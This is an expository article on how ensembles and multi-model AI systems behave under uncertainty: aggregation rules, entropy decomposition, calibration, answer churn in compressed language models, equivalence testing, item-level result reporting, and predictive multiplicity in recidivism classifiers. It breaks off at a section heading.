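# Measuring how ensembles and multi-model AI systems change behaviour under uncertainty

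## Ensembles, uncertainty and what average accuracy leaves out

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models, or runs of one model, that answer the same input. Each model or run is called a member, and a rule turns the members' answers into a single one. People build ensembles mainly because several imperfect predictors together are often more accurate than any one of them. They usually report average accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the system answers correctly, with every input counting equally.

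Average accuracy is often all anyone needs, but it doesn't show which inputs an ensemble gets wrong, or whether its members agreed when they were wrong. *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) gives the example of a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into fixed classes) that is 99% accurate and used for a high-risk task such as medical diagnosis. Its user still wants to know whether the current prediction is among the 1% that are wrong.

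The gain in accuracy comes from errors cancelling out. Suppose three members are each wrong with probability p, independently of one another. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens with probability 3p²(1−p) + p³. For p = 0.3 that is about 0.22, so three members that are each 70% accurate produce a vote that is about 78% accurate. According to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), this gain requires members that beat chance and make uncorrelated errors. With correlated errors the vote can do worse than the average member, although its error rate never exceeds twice the members' average error rate.

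### Kinds of ensemble

The classic ensemble consists of retrained copies of a model that share an architecture and a training set and differ only in their random starting weights and random training batches. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) uses ten of them. Detavernier and De Bock also train ten classifiers but vary the data instead, training each on its own bootstrap sample, which is drawn with replacement from the original training set and is the same size.

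Ensembles are easier to build with language models. These models generate text by choosing words partly at random, so one model can give different answers to the same question. *Best-of-∞* (2025) treats each answer as a draw from a distribution of possible answers. As the number of draws grows, a majority vote settles on the most common answer in that distribution. More sampling therefore reduces the effect of chance, but it does not help when the model's most common answer is wrong.

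Members can also be models built with different algorithms. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *BPE*, call such ensembles heterogeneous, and use "homogeneous" for ensembles whose members come from one model family.

The term "multi-model system" is broader and covers any arrangement in which more than one model affects the outcome. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) distinguishes routing, where the system picks a model before anything is generated, from cascades, where models try in turn until one produces an acceptable answer, and from combination, where the system puts together complete answers from several models. Only combination counts as an ensemble here. With routing, only one model answers each input, so measuring disagreement requires running the other models too.

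### Aggregation rules

The rules for combining members' answers are simple, but the choice of rule matters. Plurality voting picks the label with the most votes. *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech* (2018) points out that a majority vote strictly requires more than half the votes, though many writers use the two terms interchangeably. The mean probability rule averages the probabilities that members give to each label and picks the label with the highest average. *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017) describes a third rule, highest confidence, which takes the most confident member's answer regardless of the consensus.

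These can give three different answers from the same outputs. In this invented case, three members assign probabilities to labels A, B and C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Member 2 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Member 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Voting selects A, two to one. The most confident member picks C. Averaging selects B, though it is no member's first choice, because averaging counts second choices, which voting ignores.

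Ensembles can also weight each member's vote by its confidence. For yes-or-no predictions, *Transformer-Based Active Learning for Data-Efficient Vaccine Epitope Selection in PRRS* (2026) includes a rule that weights votes by how far each member's probability is from 0.5, so a member at 0.9 counts four times as much as one at 0.6. Any such rule assumes that one member's 0.9 means the same as another's. If it doesn't, overconfident members can dominate the average, a risk that *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) raises for image classifiers. In its experiments, correcting the members' confidence before averaging made little difference, possibly because the models were only slightly underconfident. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) notes that averaging logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, gives different confidence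 from averaging the probabilities themselves.

Giving better members a fixed higher weight helps only up to a point, as Liu and Zhang prove for weighted averages. For example, suppose that on one input model P favours the wrong one of two labels by 0.6, while model Q favours the right one by 0.2. The average is right only if P's weight is below a quarter. On another input, P favours the right label by 0.2 and Q favours the wrong one by 0.6, so P's weight must be above three quarters. No fixed weight gets both inputs right, even though one of the two models is right on each.

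### Where uncertainty comes from

Researchers usually sort uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data itself, and more training data would not remove it. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), give the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where each new reading is as noisy as the last. Ambiguous inputs and disagreement among the people who label the data are also sources of aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model lacks, including any gap in its training set. A classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat will do badly on cats, and more cat pictures would help.

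Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is applied to, as when a hospital uses a classifier trained on another hospital's records. Detavernier and De Bock count it as epistemic uncertainty, although only labelled data from the new setting can reduce it.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates variation due to the particular training data from variation due to random elements in training. Copies trained on the same dataset differ only because of randomness in training, so their disagreement need not reflect how much the answer would change with a different sample of data. Training each copy on a different bootstrap sample is an attempt to include that variation.

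Disagreement among a language model's sampled answers can be a misleading sign of error, because a question may have several right answers or no clear meaning. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested sixteen uncertainty measures on five models, using 539 triplets of questions. Each triplet had one version with a single answer, one with several valid answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War") and one so vague that the proper response was to ask for clarification. Averaged over the models, every measure became worse at identifying bad answers when the test included the vague questions and those with several valid answers. Where several answers were valid, the models' samples differed even though each was correct. On the vague questions, the models mostly settled on one reading and answered it consistently, with lower measured uncertainty than on questions they simply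 got wrong.

Uncertainty about a test score is different from the uncertainty about an answer discussed so far, but the two are easy to confuse because both produce error bars. If a system gets 80 of 100 questions right, the standard error of that score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 72% to 88%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance behind such an interval into prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently on different runs, and data noise, which comes from using these questions rather than others just as good. Averaging over more runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

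Both Wang and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommend comparing two models by the difference in their scores on each question. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang puts the smallest significant difference between two typical models at 11 points when the scores are treated as unrelated. Pairing the questions and averaging over runs reduces it to between 2 and 4 points. These methods don't show whether a particular answer is right. An ensemble tested on a million questions would have a very small error bar on its score, but its members could still be evenly divided on the next input.

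### Three systems that score 80 out of 100

Two hypothetical ensembles, A and B, each have three members and are tested on 100 yes-or-no inputs. Each gets 80 inputs right by majority vote, and its members agree on all 80. On the other 20, all of A's members are wrong, while two of B's members are wrong and one is right.

If every split input is sent to a person, which is a form of abstention, A sends nothing and its 20 errors go unnoticed. B sends exactly the 20 inputs its vote gets wrong, so none of its errors go unnoticed.

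The outcome breakdown records this difference by giving the share of inputs in each of four cases: the members all agree and are right, they all agree and are wrong, they disagree and the result is right, or they disagree and the result is wrong.

| System | Unanimous, right | Unanimous, wrong | Split, right | Split, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

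One objection to comparing A with B is that B's members are individually more accurate. They cast 260 right votes out of 300 (87%), against 80% for A's, so anyone who checked the members' own scores would have seen a difference. The objection doesn't apply to System C, whose members cast 240 right votes out of 300, the same as A's. C's majority vote also gets 80 right, but C still leaves no unnoticed errors.

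C's drawback is that it sends 40 inputs to a person, although the vote was already right on half of them. Whether C is better than A depends on how much the person's time costs, how serious an error is, and how often the person gets the answer right. If nobody acts on the splits and all errors are equally serious, A, B and C are equivalent and average accuracy is enough.

The breakdown requires the true answers, since without them one can count splits but not tell right from wrong. It also treats a vote of five to four like a vote of eight to one. However, it shows shared errors more clearly than some alternatives do. Liu and Zhang, for example, sort inputs for two models into those that only the first gets right, those that only the second gets right, and the rest. The last group combines inputs that both get right with inputs that both get wrong, so it does not separate out the shared errors,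 which disagreement cannot catch.

If the breakdown differs between two conditions, such as before and after an update, that is one example of a behavioural shift, which is a change in the distribution of what a system does. Replacing A with C would be a large behavioural shift with no change in average accuracy. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) defines the idea formally for single models. A function scores each response from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity, and the scores over many prompts form a distribution. The test checks whether the distance between the old and new models' distributions exceeds a tolerance that the auditor sets.

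They tried the test with zero tolerance on three language models whose safety training they had deliberately undone by further training. Within 2,000 samples it detected the change in almost 80% of cases, even for the altered versions closest to the original, and it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. In a comparison of seven variants of one model, however, mean toxicity changed along with the distances between distributions, so the average would have revealed the change too.

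### The entropy decomposition

Counting votes ignores confidence. The most widely used measure that includes it rests on entropy, which expresses in bits how spread out a probability distribution is: H(p) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), summed over the classes c. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. For an ensemble whose M members give distributions p₁ to p_M on one input:

- total uncertainty = H of the mean prediction, (p₁ + … + p_M) / M
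- aleatoric part = the mean of the members' own entropies, (H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)) / M
- epistemic part = total − aleatoric

The epistemic part also goes by the name of mutual information. The reasoning behind the split is that if every member is individually unsure, the input is probably ambiguous, while if each is sure of something different, the training data did not settle the matter. Here are four cases with two members and a yes-or-no question:

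| Members' probabilities of "yes" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same mean prediction (0.5) and the same total entropy (1 bit), so no one could tell them apart from the averaged output alone, even though the entropy is all aleatoric in one row and all epistemic in the other.

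The other two rows show the measure's limitations. Members at 0.3 and 0.7 favour opposite answers, yet the epistemic part is only 0.12 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the measure is known to understate disagreement when members give diffuse but distinct predictions. In the last row, both members are confident and the epistemic uncertainty is zero, but both are wrong if the true answer is "no". All 20 of System A's shared errors could be of this kind.

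*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that mutual information measures divergence between members more than ignorance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists among the measure's faults that it does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. For example, one common model of ignorance spreads members' probabilities evenly from 0 to 1. Mutual information is then about 0.28 bits, compared with a full bit for two confident members that contradict each other.

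Measures that compare members pair by pair avoid some of this but have other problems. The best-known one, based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite for the members that predict probabilities of 0 and 1.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also in doubt. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model and the features it receives. For example, the uncertainty caused by a missing blood test is irreducible for a model that never receives blood tests, but anyone who can order the test can reduce it. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) likewise argues that some sources of uncertainty don't fit either kind. Researchers still use the measure because it works fairly well in practice. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* acknowledges its drawbacks but uses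 it, citing its record in choosing which examples to label and in detecting unfamiliar inputs and misclassifications. It seems safest to treat the epistemic part as a confidence-weighted measure of disagreement, and to check separately whether that disagreement correlates with error.

### Calibration, specialists and generalists

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated.

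Calibrated members do not guarantee a calibrated ensemble. On any input, an averaged ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, because a member that prefers another label gives the winning label a lower probability than its own top choice. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) proves that if confidence equals accuracy for both the members and the ensemble, the ensemble cannot be more accurate than the average member. So if averaging calibrated members raises accuracy, the ensemble's confidence is too low. For example, averaging three independent members that are each right 70% of the time and always report 70% confidence gives 78% accuracy and an average confidence of about 62%.

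Members with identical accuracy can also contribute very different amounts to an ensemble, even when they are all perfectly calibrated. *Specialists Outperform Generalists in Ensemble Classification* (Meyen, Göppert and colleagues, 2021) compares two extreme types of member on yes-or-no questions. A generalist has the same confidence on every input, so at 70% accuracy it always reports 70% confidence. A specialist is either certain or guessing at random. To reach 70% accuracy overall, it must be certain and correct on 40% of inputs and guess on the other 60%.

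We can combine three independent members of each kind by weighting each vote by log(c / (1−c)), where c is the member's confidence on that input. This is the best possible rule in this setting.

Generalists all carry equal weight, so the rule reduces to a majority vote and gives the 78% accuracy worked out earlier. With specialists, at least one is certain on 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of inputs, and the ensemble is right on all of those. On the remaining 22%, every specialist guesses and the ensemble is right half the time, which adds 11 points and brings its accuracy to 89%.

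Meyen and colleagues prove that any three independent, calibrated members, each with 70% accuracy, form an ensemble with accuracy between 78% and 89%. In the more ordinary case where the members' confidence varies with normally distributed noise, the ensemble reaches 82%. Knowing how much information each member's output carries about the true label narrows the range. At 70% accuracy, this information ranges from 0.12 bits for a generalist to 0.4 bits for a specialist, and if it is 0.36 bits, the ensemble must reach at least 85%. Guaranteeing 95% accuracy takes seven members at 0.36 bits each, but thirteen at 0.26 bits.

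The specialists' advantage depends on the aggregation rule. Under a plain majority vote, which ignores confidence, three specialists score 78%, the same as the generalists. Averaging probabilities gives the specialists the full 89%. Following the most confident member also gives them 89%, but it lowers the generalists' score to 70%, because they are all equally confident and the rule amounts to picking one of them.

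The proof also assumes perfect calibration and independent members, conditions that real ensembles seldom meet. In Meyen and colleagues' example, each classifier examines a separately taken image of a patient's retina. Members that share an image or a training set tend to fail on the same inputs, and the ensemble's accuracy can then drop below 78%, even with the weights that would be best for independent members.

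## Compressed language models: equal scores, different answers

Language models are expensive to run, so developers often compress them. The usual method is quantization, which stores a model's internal numbers with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. To show that the smaller model is as good as the original, developers usually report that the two score about the same on a benchmark. The difference between the two scores, called the net delta, doesn't show how many items changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The share of items that changed in either direction is called the churn.

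*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses published item-by-item results to compare compressed models with their originals. It covers 1,707 comparisons, each of one pair of models on one task, with models from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median net delta was 2.2 percentage points, and the median churn was 12%, about five times as much. In 145 comparisons the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

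The factor of five depends somewhat on the calculation. Singh divides the median churn by the median net delta. Computing the ratio within each comparison first gives a median of 3.85, excluding the 145 comparisons with a net delta of zero. Most of the data (1,398 comparisons) came from volunteers' compressed versions of 2023 models, with a median churn of 13.7%. The other 309 came from one vendor's later releases, with a median churn of 4.8%. The net delta was smaller by almost the same factor, so the ratio stayed at about five. Neither group is a random sample, since people chose which models to submit and the vendor tested its own.

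### How the changes cancel

In the most extreme of the 145 ties, a 7-billion-parameter model and its compressed version answered the same 198 high-school geography questions. Each got 85 right, or 43%.

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 51 | 34 |
| Original wrong | 34 | 79 |

After compression, the model got 34 items (17.17%) wrong that the original had got right, and another 34 right that the original had got wrong. The two scores were therefore equal, although 34% of the items had changed between right and wrong (the churn). The compressed model lost two in five of the original's correct answers. This case is unusual because the test is short, which makes exact ties more likely by chance, and the model comes from the older group. Median churn across all 145 ties was 7.2%.

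Two models' accuracy scores set limits on churn but don't determine the exact amount. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a 90% accurate model and its 91% accurate successor. If the successor keeps every right answer and adds a few, churn is 1%. If the two models have no errors in common, churn is 19%. The paper counts any changed prediction as churn, including a change from one wrong answer to another, which Singh's main measure leaves out.

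Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced the measure for compressed language models and called the changes "flips". They tested six quantization schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

They also explained why changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly balance. Models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. The most probable option leads the runner-up by less, so a small disturbance is more likely to swap them. In one test, a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model changed 13.2% of the original's wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones. This difference helps offset the fact that, on a question with four options, a change to a wrong answer has only about a one in three chance of making it right, while any change to a right answer makes it wrong.

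If the original model was 60% accurate, 3.0% of all items change from right to wrong, and 5.3% change from a wrong answer to a different answer. If a third of those new answers are right, 1.8% of items change from wrong to right. Accuracy then falls by only 1.2 points, while churn, the share of items that switch between right and wrong in either direction, is 4.8%. Dutta and colleagues say the odds of switching to the right answer are typically better than one in three, because the remaining options are not equally likely. That makes the net loss smaller.

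If compression mostly changes decisions a model is unsure about, the rate of change on familiar material may poorly predict the rate elsewhere. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compressed a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among named options, and counted the decisions that differed from those of the full-precision version. Rounding to 4 bits changed 4.3% of decisions on items like those in its training data, but 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks. Rounding to 16 bits, a much milder reduction, changed 0.2% and 2.2% respectively. The model does little better than chance on the public questions, so many of its decisions there were probably close calls before compression. The gap might be smaller for a model that answered unfamiliar questions well.

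### Churn without any loss of quality

Some churn occurs even when nobody has changed the model. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 twice on the same 25,282 items with identical settings, and 1.3% of the items changed between right and wrong. Computers round at every step of a calculation, so small changes in the order of the steps can eventually change a word in the output. Moving the model to different hardware or serving software raised churn to between 2.4% and 2.8%. But when Khan and Tiwari reran their full-precision model with other batch sizes and orderings, none of its 2,294 decisions changed. Anyone who reports churn should therefore measure this background level on their own system.

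A more serious objection is that churn doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Kübler and colleagues tested two 8-bit versions of the same Llama model with almost equal churn, 8.7% and 9.0%. The first lost no accuracy, while the second lost 0.79 percentage points. In the first, roughly 1,100 answers went from right to wrong and about as many went from wrong to right. In the second, about 1,240 went from right to wrong and only 1,040 from wrong to right.

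Kübler and colleagues test for degradation using only the items where one model was right and the other wrong. If the two models are equally accurate, each of these items is as likely to have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so the number that went wrong should behave like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. A split as uneven as 1,240 to 1,040 would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tries. The method, a one-sided version of McNemar's 1947 test, can detect accuracy losses as small as 0.3 points. They conclude that accuracy, analysed with proper statistics, is a better sign of degradation than churn.

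They are right about degradation, but churn measures how many results change. Dutta and colleagues argue that this matters because a compressed model is supposed to imitate the original. They also found that models with many flips did worse in open-ended conversation, as judged by GPT-4, even when their accuracy on multiple-choice questions had barely changed. They concede that accuracy alone might be enough if the benchmark closely matches the model's intended task.

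### Testing for equivalence

A non-significant result on McNemar's test doesn't show that two models are equivalent. Suppose two models answer the same 100 items, and each gets five right that the other gets wrong. The test will find no significant difference. But the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.10/100), or about 3 percentage points, so the true difference could plausibly be as large as 6 points in either direction.

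An equivalence test reverses the usual assumption of no difference. The tester first sets a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, say 2 points. The test assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and the data must separately rule out a loss of 2 points or more and a gain of 2 points or more. At the usual 5% error rate, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2. The test is paired, so it uses the difference between the models on each item.

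Most of the comparisons Singh collected were too small to establish either equivalence or a difference. For the older models, 4.9% of comparisons passed an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, 26.5% showed a significant difference, and about 69% did neither. For the newer models, 78% did neither.

The number of items needed depends on the margin m and on the disagreement rate d, which here means the same as churn:

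n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²

The formula includes the disagreement rate, d, because the difference between the models on any one item is −1, 0 or +1, and the variance of that difference is d when breaks and heals balance. The 1.645 sets the 5% error rate, and the 0.842 is meant to give the test an 80% chance of passing when the models are equally accurate.

Singh applies the formula to two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one compressed with GPTQ and the other with AWQ. Their average scores on 1,000 school maths problems differed by 0.58 points, but 9.12% of problems were right only with GPTQ and 8.54% only with AWQ, so only one version was right on 17.66%. With a 2-point margin, the formula requires (2.487 × 0.420 / 0.02)², or 2,730 problems, nearly three times as many as Singh ran.

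That number is too low for its stated purpose. With 0.842 in the formula, each of the two one-sided tests has an 80% chance of passing, but equivalence requires both. If the models are equally accurate, the chance that both pass is about 60%. Raising that chance to 80% means replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which requires about 3,781 items. A small real difference between the models would require even more.

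The number of items required depends little on how hard a benchmark is. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, has a typical churn of 14.0% in Singh's data and needs 2,164 items by the original formula. GPQA is harder, but its typical churn is 4.8% and it needs only 749 items. The margin matters much more, because halving it quadruples the number of items.

Singh proposes that anyone who claims two models are equivalent should do five things:

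1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report churn beside the net delta.
4. State how many items the evaluation used and how many it needed.
5. Release the output for every item.

None of the 16 published equivalence claims that Singh audited came with a margin declared in advance or item-level outputs for the tasks in question, so readers had no way to check them. Five were reported in too little detail for anyone to check the numbers. Of the other eleven, ten were tested on enough items for a 2-point margin, even under the stricter count. The exception was the paper that introduced GPTQ, which used 1,838 items against an estimated requirement of 2,010, though 1,838 would have been enough if its churn was slightly lower than Singh assumed.

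Comparing the methods on a single compression run can also mislead. Both GPTQ and AWQ use a small sample of text to decide how to round a model's numbers. Singh repeated the comparison with five samples, for four models on two benchmarks. In five of the eight model-benchmark pairs, the choice of sample determined which method scored higher. Averaging over the five runs gave a more stable ranking in most cases.

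### Replacing a member of an ensemble

All these comparisons are between single models, but churn can be computed from any two records of right and wrong answers to the same items, including records from ensembles. Someone who replaces one member of an ensemble can therefore compute the net delta and churn of the ensemble's final answers, and run the equivalence test, in the same way.

How much a new member changes an ensemble's answers depends on the aggregation rule. When three members answer yes-or-no questions by majority vote, replacing one changes the result only where the new member disagrees with the old one and the other two are split. If the new member disagrees with the old one on 18% of items, the other two split on 20%, and these events are independent, 3.6% of results would change. The real figure is probably higher, because hard items tend to cause both, but it can't exceed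 18%.

When an ensemble averages probabilities, its answer can change even if no member's answer does. If three members give "yes" probabilities of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.20, the average is 0.53 and the ensemble answers "yes". If the first member is replaced by one that gives 0.75, the average falls to 0.47 and the ensemble answers "no", although the new member also answers "yes".

A replacement can also change how often the members split without changing any final answer. Churn misses this, but the outcome breakdown shows it.

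### Do ensembles give steadier answers after retraining?

Developers also retrain whole systems as new data arrive. Equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, which is called predictive multiplicity, so retraining can change many answers without changing accuracy. In *Wisdom of the Ensemble*, Wang, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) prove that when an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, retraining shifts that average no more than it shifts the members' probabilities on average. This doesn't guarantee fewer changed answers, because even a small shift can change the predicted label.

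They trained each system three times, on successively larger versions of a dataset, and compared its answers on a fixed test set. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs, and a set of questions from Yahoo! Answers, to be sorted by topic. Each ensemble had twenty members that differed in their random starting weights and in the order of the training data. The ensemble results below come from averaging the members' probabilities. Churn is twice the difference between accuracy and the share of items that both versions got right, calculated from their figures.

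| Dataset | System | Accuracy | Same answer after retraining | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Single model | 85.8% | 85.4% | 12.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 89.1% | 92.8% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Single model | 67.6% | 67.2% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 75.6% | 85.7% | 8.7% |
| Yahoo! Answers | Single model | 63.7% | 88.5% | 6.7% |
| Yahoo! Answers | Ensemble | 65.6% | 92.8% | 6.0% |

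The ensembles gave steadier answers on all three datasets and cut churn by at least half on the photographs. On Yahoo! Answers, the share of answers that changed fell from 11.5% to 7.2%, but churn fell by less than a percentage point. Most of the extra consistency there came from the ensemble repeating a wrong answer where a single model would have switched to another wrong one.

*Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) attributes most of the reduction in churn to the ensembles' higher accuracy, since more accurate systems have fewer errors to disagree about. Higher accuracy can't fully explain the results on the photographs, where the error rate fell by about a quarter but churn fell by half or more. The paper also notes that both the old and the new system must be ensembles, so the method doesn't help someone who has already deployed a single model.

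Computing time is another limitation of ensembles. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) found that ensembles beat its own method on both accuracy and churn, but noted that they multiply training and running time by the number of members. Wang and colleagues shortened training by saving several members from each training run. Training twenty members this way took three to five times as long as training one model, instead of twenty times as long, with almost the same consistency. Running the twenty members still takes as long as before.

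More recent work suggests that the benefit depends on why the answers change. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained small networks on nine chemistry datasets, each time with a fresh bootstrap sample of the training data. Two networks differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, but they gave different labels to between 8.0% and 21.8% of the test items. Ensembles whose five members shared one bootstrap sample did not reliably reduce this disagreement. When each member had its own sample, the share of changed labels fell by 40% to 54% on every dataset, with no loss of accuracy.

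The training data probably explain the difference from the 2020 results. Wang and colleagues' successive training sets were large and overlapped heavily, so much of the change between versions would have come from randomness in training, which averaging over starting weights reduces. In the chemistry experiments, the training sets ranged from 304 to 4,658 items, and two bootstrap samples had only about 40% of the original items in common. Variation in the data mattered more there, and members trained on the same sample all share its peculiarities.

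Prastalo and Jablonka also trained pairs of networks on different samples with a penalty for disagreeing with each other. This reduced changed labels by a further 45% (the median across datasets) compared with an ordinary pair trained on separate samples. The penalty may make disagreement less useful as a warning, because networks trained to agree will presumably disagree less often, including on inputs they get wrong.

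### The case for publishing every item

Nobody can compute churn from average scores, which is one reason to publish results item by item. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argue for this practice across AI evaluation in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*. One of their examples is a system that was better at breast cancer screening than six radiologists overall, but missed several cancers that all six had found. Only the individual cases showed that the system and the radiologists could catch each other's mistakes. They recommend breaking results down by features that affect performance, designing benchmarks that vary those features systematically, and releasing the results and details of every test item. They cite an analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results.

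*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents an archive called OpenEval, with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. One analysis used a test of simple deduction, with questions such as which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. The researchers grouped items by which models tended to get them right. The groups matched the correct answers, with "wolf" items in one group and "sheep" items in another. This pattern, which an average score would not have revealed, suggests that scores partly reflected each model's tendency to name particular animals, in addition to any skill at deduction.

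For an ensemble, the record must include each member's answer, since the final answers alone don't give the outcome breakdown. An archive of many models' answers to the same items also lets researchers estimate how often those models would fail together, without running them again.

One objection to releasing items is that future models may train on them and then score well from memory. The OpenEval paper argues that releases can be delayed or restricted to verified users, and that a public record makes it easier to remove known test items from training data. Another objection is the extra work, but the responses already exist once an evaluation has run, so most of the effort goes into converting and checking files. According to Singh, such a file is a few megabytes for a benchmark of a few thousand items.

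### The case for averages

When all errors are equally harmful, the expected harm per item is the error rate times the harm of one error, so average accuracy is enough to calculate it. The 34% churn in the compressed geography model is irrelevant to someone who never used the original, but it matters to people who had learned which of the original's answers to trust, and in any setting where some errors are worse than others.

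Averages also need less data than detailed breakdowns. A score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points on 1,000 items, but 4 points on each of ten topics with 100 items, which is too large to detect modest differences. This objection doesn't apply to churn, which is also an average over the whole test. A churn of 17.66% on 1,000 items has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

Third, a single average leaves less room to choose a flattering result. Someone who checks 20 independent measures, each with a 5% false alarm rate, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference where none exists. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend choosing the features of interest in advance and correcting for the number of comparisons.

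Fixing a protocol in advance doesn't remove all discretion. Singh did this for an audit of equivalence claims, but one passage about which margin to apply was open to interpretation. As Singh revised the reading of that passage and corrected other decisions, the number of evaluations that looked too small went from one to five, then to four, then back to one. Singh disclosed each version, so readers can see how much the count depended on those choices.

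Averages also involve choices. According to Burnell and colleagues, the overall score on the leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, gives understanding sports as much weight as causal reasoning. Singh also found that changing the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text raised one model's score on maths problems from 23.2% to 56.6%, even though the text stayed the same. If evaluators fix the main average, its margin and the scoring rule in advance, and then release the item records, readers can tell which result was planned and test any other pattern they find on new data.

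## Recidivism and medical classifiers: decisions that depend on which model was trained

When a model helps decide who gets parole or how doctors treat a patient, predictive multiplicity means that a person's outcome can depend on which of several equally accurate models the developer happened to train. Researchers measure it by training many such models and recording how each person's prediction varies across them.

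In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 simple classifiers on COMPAS, a widely studied dataset on reoffending in the United States. Each was trained on a different random part of the same training data. All 100 predicted that one person would reoffend, but they were about evenly divided on another. If one of the models were picked at random, the second person's prediction would be close to a coin toss.

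### The self-consistency score

Cooper and colleagues measure this variation with the self-consistency score, which is the chance that two models drawn from the set agree about a given person. If B models cast B₀ votes for "no" and B₁ votes for "yes", the score is:

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Suppose ten models split seven to three. They form 45 pairs, of which 7 × 3 = 21 disagree, so the score is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53. That is low for what looks like a clear majority. Full agreement scores 1, and an even split scores close to 0.5 when there are many models. With ten models, an even split scores 0.44, because no model is paired with itself.

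The score doesn't require the true answers, which is useful when outcomes take years to emerge or when official records are biased. For the same reason, it can't show whether the majority is right. Cooper and colleagues note that a set of models can be perfectly self-consistent and still be wrong.

For their main measurements, they trained 101 random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, on bootstrap samples of the training data. On COMPAS, about half the people scored below 0.7, meaning that at least 19 of the 101 forests made a different prediction from the majority. Nearly a quarter scored about 0.5. Combining many trees grown from one training sample therefore did not remove the variation between samples. The chemistry experiments described earlier had a similar result.

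This matters for fairness research, which often compares error rates between groups using a single model. On COMPAS, the forests' error rates differed little between racial groups on average, even though many individual predictions were arbitrary. On Old Adult, an income dataset, most people scored above 0.9, but predictions for men varied more than those for women. Cooper and colleagues found that most of the standard fairness benchmarks were close to fair once they allowed for this variation, before they applied any correction. Some of the unfairness that earlier studies tried to fix may therefore have resulted from which model they happened to train.

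### Seventy-eight models for prisoners in Catalonia

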